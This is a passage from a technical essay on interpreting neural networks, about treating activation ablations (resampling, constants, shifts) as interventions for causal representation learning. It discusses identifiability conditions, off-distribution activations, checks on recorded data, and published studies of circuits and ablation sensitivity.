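The two hard interventions recover the most and move z₂ furthest, but the shift moves z₂ further than the halved link does and identifies less. A shift of 0.1 would move z₂ by only 0.17 conditional standard deviations and would have the same identification guarantee as the larger shift. Researchers can make a shift or a change in a link as small as they like. They have less control over how unusual the new combinations are under a hard intervention, because the natural dependence largely determines this.

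For two standard normal variables with correlation ρ, resampling one of them puts it at a typical (root-mean-square) distance of

√((1 + ρ²)/(1 − ρ²))

conditional standard deviations from its expected value. This is 1 if ρ = 0, the same as in ordinary data, 2.1 if ρ = 0.8 and 10 if ρ = 0.99. The more closely two features go together in ordinary text, the less natural it is to resample one without the other.

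The information gained from resampling grows with the strength of the correlation ρ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ordinary and resampled distributions, which von Kügelgen and colleagues use to measure causal influence, is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). It is 0 if ρ = 0, 0.51 if ρ = 0.8 and 1.96 if ρ = 0.99. A divergence of 0 means that the intervention leaves the distribution unchanged, so an informative intervention has to change how often combinations of values occur.

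Resampling does not have to create combinations of values that never occur in ordinary runs. Theorems that compare densities require every combination to have positive density in every dataset. The running example barely meets this requirement. When z₁ = 2, z₂ is −1 or lower in about 7 in a million ordinary runs and in 16% of resampled runs. This difference does not invalidate the theorem, but a network's training would have included very few examples from this region. The theorems assume that the network's equations hold equally well there, and only an experiment could show whether they do.

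### When later layers ignore the difference

The main reply to these concerns is that an unnatural activation does no harm if what is unnatural about it doesn't affect later computation. In the simplest case, which is also why different steering vectors can be equivalent, adding a vector that the next layer's weights map to zero changes nothing downstream. Grant and colleagues extend this to any later computation. They also describe a variable that affects the output only through its sign and is usually large when another variable is large. Copying in a smaller value with the same sign creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but doesn't change the output.

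This reply has limits. The effects of v may cancel only in the final result, in which case a claim about the individual steps is wrong even though the output is right. A change can also be harmless in the tested contexts but not in others, as the example with the context variable shows. Grant and colleagues therefore judge whether a change is harmless relative to a particular claim about the network.

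If the later layers completely ignore a difference, it cannot be identified from the observations x, because x contains no trace of it. In the example with the sign, the mixing function is not injective because it discards the variable's size. The reply therefore holds for an ablation only if the ablation's effect has both an unnatural part that later layers ignore and an informative part that they process as usual.

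*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tests whether researchers can tell harmless from harmful cases. Liu and Chen planted extra pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off showed exactly which interventions had produced the intended answer through them.

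The distance from an edited activation to the nearest natural one was a poor way to detect these cases. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about gendered pronouns, and at most 0.62 on a second task. Scores below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit may be enough to trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the normal mechanism often takes a larger one. A method that Grant and colleagues proposed for recognising harmless divergence did better in some cases, but its scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

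Searching for an effective intervention made the problem worse. Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search on the models with planted pathways. In the pronoun task, for pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions it found got most of their effect from the planted pathway. An ablation with a fixed rule, such as resampling, is not optimized to find such a pathway, though it could still trigger one by chance.

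The evidence from unmodified models is more reassuring. Liu and Chen forced later neurons to stay within their ordinary ranges and measured how much of each intervention's effect disappeared. For standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task depended heavily on neurons outside these ranges. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that excluded the most important directions. When it excluded one or four directions, about 30% of its successes on a subject–verb agreement task depended on such neurons.

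In a control experiment, the same check caught 80% to 94% of the planted cases in which individual neurons left their ordinary ranges, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. Resample ablation inserts ordinary values in unusual combinations, so later layers may respond abnormally to it more often than the low rate measured in unmodified models.

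## Designing and checking ablation data for identification

No published study appears to run a causal representation learning algorithm on ablation data from a trained network. The closest work on language models uses natural text. The theorems' conditions still suggest how to build suitable ablation data, and researchers can test many of these conditions because they can read any activation and rerun any prompt. The procedure as a whole is inferred from the conditions, and the published evidence concerns only its separate steps.

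### Choosing the variable, the layer and the theorem

A researcher first has to choose the variable to edit and the later layer at which to record the observations x. The layers in between act as the mixing function, so having fewer layers keeps that function simpler. If those layers include an attention step, x also depends on activations at earlier tokens, which then count as latent variables too. Recording x before the next attention step avoids this.

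Whole components are often too coarse to be intervention targets. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* identified the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that mattered most for each of six tasks. With one selection method, ablating a task's own components lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's components. For individual neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. A head or block therefore probably carries variables that many tasks use. But even within a task, the important neurons vary widely between prompts. Those that mattered on at least half of a task's prompts typically made up only about 4% of the important neurons on any one prompt.

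The researcher should choose the theorem next, because it determines which ablation to use. Setting variables to constants is suitable if the layers in between are close to polynomial. If the mixing is unrestricted, the researcher should resample each variable from two distributions. Adding vectors is enough to predict the effects of further steering, but not to find causal arrows.

The researcher should also label each dataset with the component edited. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) explains that if all intervention targets are unknown, the same dataset may have completely different targets in models that fit equally well. If the targets are known and include every variable, each learned variable corresponds to exactly one true variable. Ablation labels are less informative because they specify the component but not the latent variable it carries.

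### Covering every variable

Most of the theorems require at least one intervention on every latent variable. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and a residual stream with 768 dimensions. If one layer of the stream encodes 768 latent variables, ablating each head separately would provide too few datasets. Editing directions would provide enough, but the computation may be too large. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that one earlier method for time series ran out of memory above 200 dimensions and another failed to scale beyond 16.

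Using a narrower set of prompts reduces the number of latent variables, because a feature that has the same value on every prompt becomes part of the mixing function. The results then apply only to that kind of prompt. If the encoding is linear and has no superposition, the number of latent variables equals the number of directions in which ordinary activations vary.

Each ablation also has to change the distribution of the recorded data, or it is an empty intervention. The researcher can train a classifier to distinguish ablated from ordinary recordings and test it on new prompts. If the classifier does no better than chance, the ablation should not count towards the required number of interventions.

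### Varying the replacement

Repeating an ablation with a second constant can reveal an error. In the running example, z₂ = 0.8z₁ + 0.6e, x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₁ − z₂. In the version where x₂ is capped at 5, setting z₂ to −10 made x₂ constant, so the researcher mistook x₂ for the target. Setting z₂ to 0 makes x₁ − x₂ constant instead. Both values of z₂ should make the same combination constant, so the disagreement shows that the mixing function has a different form at one value than at the other.

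The same test can detect some soft interventions that a researcher has mistaken for hard ones. The procedure for hard interventions returns 3x₁ − 7x₂ if an ablation halves the link from z₁ to z₂, and 2x₁ − 3x₂ if it cuts the link to a quarter of its original strength. Hard interventions would return x₁ − x₂ both times. The test fails if both ablations leave the same dependence in place, for example when a researcher resamples twice from prompts with the same template.

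### Signatures in the recorded data

Each type of intervention on z₂ changes the data differently. The last column gives the correlation between z₂ with the edit and z₂ without it, on the same prompts.

| Edit of z₂ | Variance of x₁ | Variance of x₂ | Covariance | Signature | Correlation of old and new z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | x₁ − x₂ stops varying | None, as the new value is constant |
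| Resampled | 2 | 2 | 0 | z₂ no longer depends on z₁ | 0 |
| Link from z₁ halved | 2.32 | 0.72 | 0.48 | z₂ depends less on z₁ | 0.94 |
| Shifted by 1 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0 | Only the means change | 1 |

When an ablation sets a variable to a constant, the researcher should look for a combination whose variance is much lower than on ordinary data. Here the variance of x₁ − x₂ falls from 4 to 0. The comparison is necessary because some directions hardly vary even on ordinary prompts.

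If the latent model and the mixing are both linear, the precision matrices that Squires and colleagues compare provide another test of whether an ablation changed only one latent variable. The matrices with and without an intervention on one variable differ by a matrix of rank 1 or 2. If the rank is clearly higher, the ablation changed several variables or one of the linearity assumptions is wrong.

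The correlation in the last column is the easiest test of whether an ablation is hard, because the researcher can read the component directly. It also works when the replacement value comes from a matched prompt. In the earlier example z = h + 0.5k + 0.3e, where h is the template, replacing z with its value on another prompt with the same h gives a correlation of 0.75, while independent resampling would give 0. A correlation of 0 does not rule out nonlinear dependence, so a thorough test would also use a nonlinear model to try to predict the new value from the old one.

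### Variables that should not change

McGrath and colleagues treat a network's compute graph as its causal graph, so the researcher knows in advance which activations an ablation can affect. Everything computed before the ablation, or in parallel with it, should be identical with and without it, and any difference would point to a bug in the code.

This check is more informative when applied to recovered latent variables. Suppose the estimate of z₁ is z₁ + 0.3z₂. Its variance is 1.57 in ordinary data but 1.09 after resampling z₂. A correct estimate of z₁ would have kept the same distribution, because z₂ does not influence z₁.

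Variables in the same layer allow a stricter test because they do not influence one another. An ablation that targets one of them should leave the estimates of all the others unchanged on every prompt. Most of the theorems do not use matched runs, so the researcher can fit the algorithm to unmatched data and keep the matched runs for this test. A failure could mean that the unmixing is wrong, that the component carries several variables, or that later layers respond abnormally to the ablation.

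Matched runs can also reveal a mistake that the separate distributions cannot. With the halved link, the procedure for hard interventions returns u = z₂ − 0.4z₁, and the separate distributions are exactly what they would be if the ablation had resampled u. But on matched prompts, the old and new values of u have a correlation of 0.83 because both contain the same e, whereas resampling would give a correlation of 0.

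### Making the intervention distribution part of the claim

The result of an intervention experiment is an average over inputs and edits. Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity requires researchers to state the distributions of both as part of the claim. The method then gives a confidence interval for the average that remains valid even if researchers check the results repeatedly and stop when they look convincing.

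In one experiment, Asiaee took a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and simplified its 512-unit second hidden layer in several ways. Each trial replaced the activations of randomly selected retained units with values from another image, then compared the original and simplified networks' predictions. The table shows how often the predictions agreed when the simplified network kept 256 units.

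| Simplification | Each unit swapped with probability 0.5 | Each unit swapped with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 0.689 | 0.990 |
| Merge units with learned affine maps | 0.559 | 0.984 |
| Keep random units | 0.521 | 0.954 |

At a swap probability of 0.5, no simplified network reached 0.90 agreement with the original. At 0.1, all three in the table did, and 64 trials were enough to establish this with 95% confidence for the first. A claim that a simplified network agrees with the original is therefore incomplete without the swap probability.

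Asiaee tested groups of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence about two people. Asiaee ran the model on altered prompts but restored these heads' activations from the original prompts. This recovered an average of 95.9% to 97.2% of the model's normal preference for the correct name. For the 13-head group, 357 trials were enough to establish that recovery was at least 95%.

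Asiaee stresses that the method addresses estimation, not identification, so a narrow interval around 0.97 does not show that the heads correspond to the right causal variables. The method could still help with the checks above, for example by estimating how often an ablation changes a variable that should have stayed the same. By the paper's simplest formula, 738 randomly sampled runs are enough to estimate such a proportion to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, if the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance.

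### How much results depend on the ablation

Researchers who study circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour, have compared ablations in more detail. They commonly test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. The original study of the two-person task in GPT-2 reported that 87% remained. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other reasonable choices of ablation and obtained some scores above 100% and others below 0%. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating individual connections gave higher scores than ablating whole components. Results also varied widely between prompts, so a circuit can score well on average but fail on many prompts.

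Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers compiled from known programs rather than trained. One program computes the proportion of earlier characters that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the correct circuit includes the connection, whereas resampling leaves the information unchanged, so the correct circuit excludes it. In causal representation learning, zeroing the connection is a do-intervention and resampling it is an empty intervention. Once Miller and colleagues compared the output of three circuit-finding algorithms with the correct circuit for the matching ablation, all three recovered it perfectly.

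More recent results suggest that some conclusions are less sensitive to the choice of ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeated its zero-ablation tests with mean ablation in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, and its main conclusions stayed the same. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy drops from the two ablations correlated at 0.97 for heads and feed-forward blocks, and at 0.80 or 0.86 for neurons, depending on how the neurons were selected.

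The two findings are compatible because Miller and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit, which is usually most of the network, while the 2026 study ablated the circuit itself. Neither result shows that two ablations are interchangeable for identification. The 2026 study computed a separate mean for each token position, so its mean ablation depends on position, whereas zero ablation does not. Similar drops in accuracy can also come from very different distributions of activations.

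A drop in accuracy may not depend on what the component computed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) compared mean ablation with a control that shuffles the change between channels. This keeps the size and location of the change but breaks its connection to the block's output. The comparison used 50,000 images and MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention with Mamba layers. In the smallest version, ablating one block lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points, and the control lowered it by almost as much. The 90% interval for the average difference was −0.044 to +0.016 points. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, mean ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the control, so the comparison can detect an effect of what a block computed.

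Researchers who choose targets by how much damage ablation causes may therefore pick sensitive places in the network instead of components that carry the variable of interest. The shuffled control could also test a signature, such as a combination of channels that stays constant. Mean ablation holds every channel of the block's output constant, while the control holds only a few combinations constant, such as the sum of all channels. If a combination is also constant under the control, it is weak evidence for a particular latent variable.

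Kousar and Zia also found that the result depended on which images they used to compute the mean. When they tested larger images with means from images of the same size, real ablations did 0.23 points more damage than the control. The difference disappeared when the means came from smaller images.

### Keeping edited activations close to natural ones

A researcher can measure how far an ablation moves activations and compare that with the distance between two natural samples, as Grant and colleagues did. They recommend reporting any divergence that affects later layers and testing the same intervention in different contexts. They also suggest checking whether an edit activates units that are inactive on natural inputs.

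One remedy is to move the edited activation back among the natural ones. Grant and colleagues tried this in their hand-built network, where the edit had made the network classify a class B input as class A by activating a normally inactive unit. When they projected the edited vector onto mixtures of natural class A activations, the unit stayed inactive and the network no longer classified the input as class A. Projection changes the edit, so the researcher would have to check again which type of intervention it is.

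The counterfactual latent loss is applied earlier, while a method is learning which directions to edit. If the edited activation should have the value u for one variable and w for another, Grant and colleagues average natural activations with these values and penalise the edited activation for differing from that average in position or direction. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence without making the intervention less accurate.

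A version of the loss was tested on simulated activations with ten classes and two causal dimensions. One set of directions was trained only to produce the right behaviour, and another was trained only with the new loss. The table shows the earth mover's distance between edited and natural activations along the causal dimensions, and how often the edit produced the intended class.

| Training | Distance | Accuracy |
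|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| Counterfactual latent loss only | 0.007 | 0.9988 |

Lower divergence was also associated with better transfer. Grant and colleagues trained directions on one group of classes and tested them on another, and differences in divergence explained 73% of the variation in accuracy there. The task was simple, though, and they warn that a smaller divergence does not guarantee that an edit avoids hidden pathways.

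Using the loss for identification also requires labels for the causal variables, which a causal representation learning algorithm is supposed to recover. Hard interventions often create combinations of values that never occur naturally, and the loss has no natural target for these. Even for natural combinations, the average may behave unusually, as the class A mean did in the hand-built network.

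### Repeating the test on a network with known variables

The most direct test of the whole procedure is to run it on a network whose variables are known. Compiled transformers are one option, but many of their variables take only a few discrete values, which violates the assumptions of theorems that require continuous densities. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) instead trains a network to have the same internal causal structure as a chosen model, by making the two respond alike when a researcher copies values between runs. If the chosen model has continuous variables, the trained network might fit those assumptions more closely.

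The researcher could ablate each known variable, give the algorithm only the recordings from a later layer, and compare its estimates with the true values. Repeating this with constants increasingly far from the normal range would show where recovery starts to fail. The comparison should include the causal arrows, since an algorithm can recover a wrong variable that correlates strongly with the right one.

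A trained language model doesn't come with true values to compare the recovered variables against, and plausible labels for those variables can't replace such a comparison. Joshi and colleagues point out that features from a sparse autoencoder can be interpretable without being unique or identifiable. Fitting the algorithm several times from different random starting points would show whether it finds the same variables each time, though stable estimates can still be wrong.

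### Using variation in natural text

Methods for language models currently avoid edited activations by relying on differences that already occur in text. Sparse shift autoencoders use pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. Song and colleagues use the order of the words instead. In its simplest form, their model is

xₜ = Gzₜ,  zₜ = Bzₜ₋₁ + Mzₜ + εₜ

where xₜ is the activation at token t, zₜ holds the latent concepts and εₜ is independent noise. B describes the influence of concepts at the previous token, and M the influence of concepts at the same token. Earlier concepts change which later concepts are likely, so the preceding text provides the variation that interventions would otherwise supply.

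Their theorem identifies the concepts up to order and scale under three main conditions:

- Every combination of concept values has positive probability density, and the density is smooth.
- Earlier concepts change the distribution of later ones in enough different ways. Gaussian noise would violate this condition in the linear model, because the derivatives that the theorem compares would be constant.
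- The connections between concepts are sparse. No concept may have a neighbour that is also connected to all its other neighbours.

To identify the causal graph as well, connected concepts at the same token must have different causes at earlier tokens.

Because the model is linear, it scales much better than the earlier methods. In simulations with up to 1,024 dimensions, the correlation between recovered and true concepts was about 0.9. Song and colleagues also trained the method on the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, over 50 million tokens of text. In American legal documents, the method linked a feature for "appeals" to a later feature for "affirmed", which matches how courts report their decisions. On standard measures of feature quality, it performed about as well as ordinary sparse autoencoders.

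The main examples used 3,072 features for activations with only 768 dimensions, so the linear mixing is not invertible and the theorem does not cover these examples. Song and colleagues also trained a version with 768 features, which matches the theory.

The link between "appeals" and "affirmed" describes a regularity in legal writing that the activations reflect, rather than a direct causal effect inside the network. When a transformer reads a fixed text, an activation at one layer cannot influence later tokens' activations at the same layer, because information moves between tokens only on the way to higher layers. Editing the "appeals" feature would therefore leave the later "affirmed" feature at that layer unchanged. To test whether the network uses "appeals" to predict "affirmed", a researcher could ablate the "appeals" feature and measure the effect on higher layers or on the predicted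 words.
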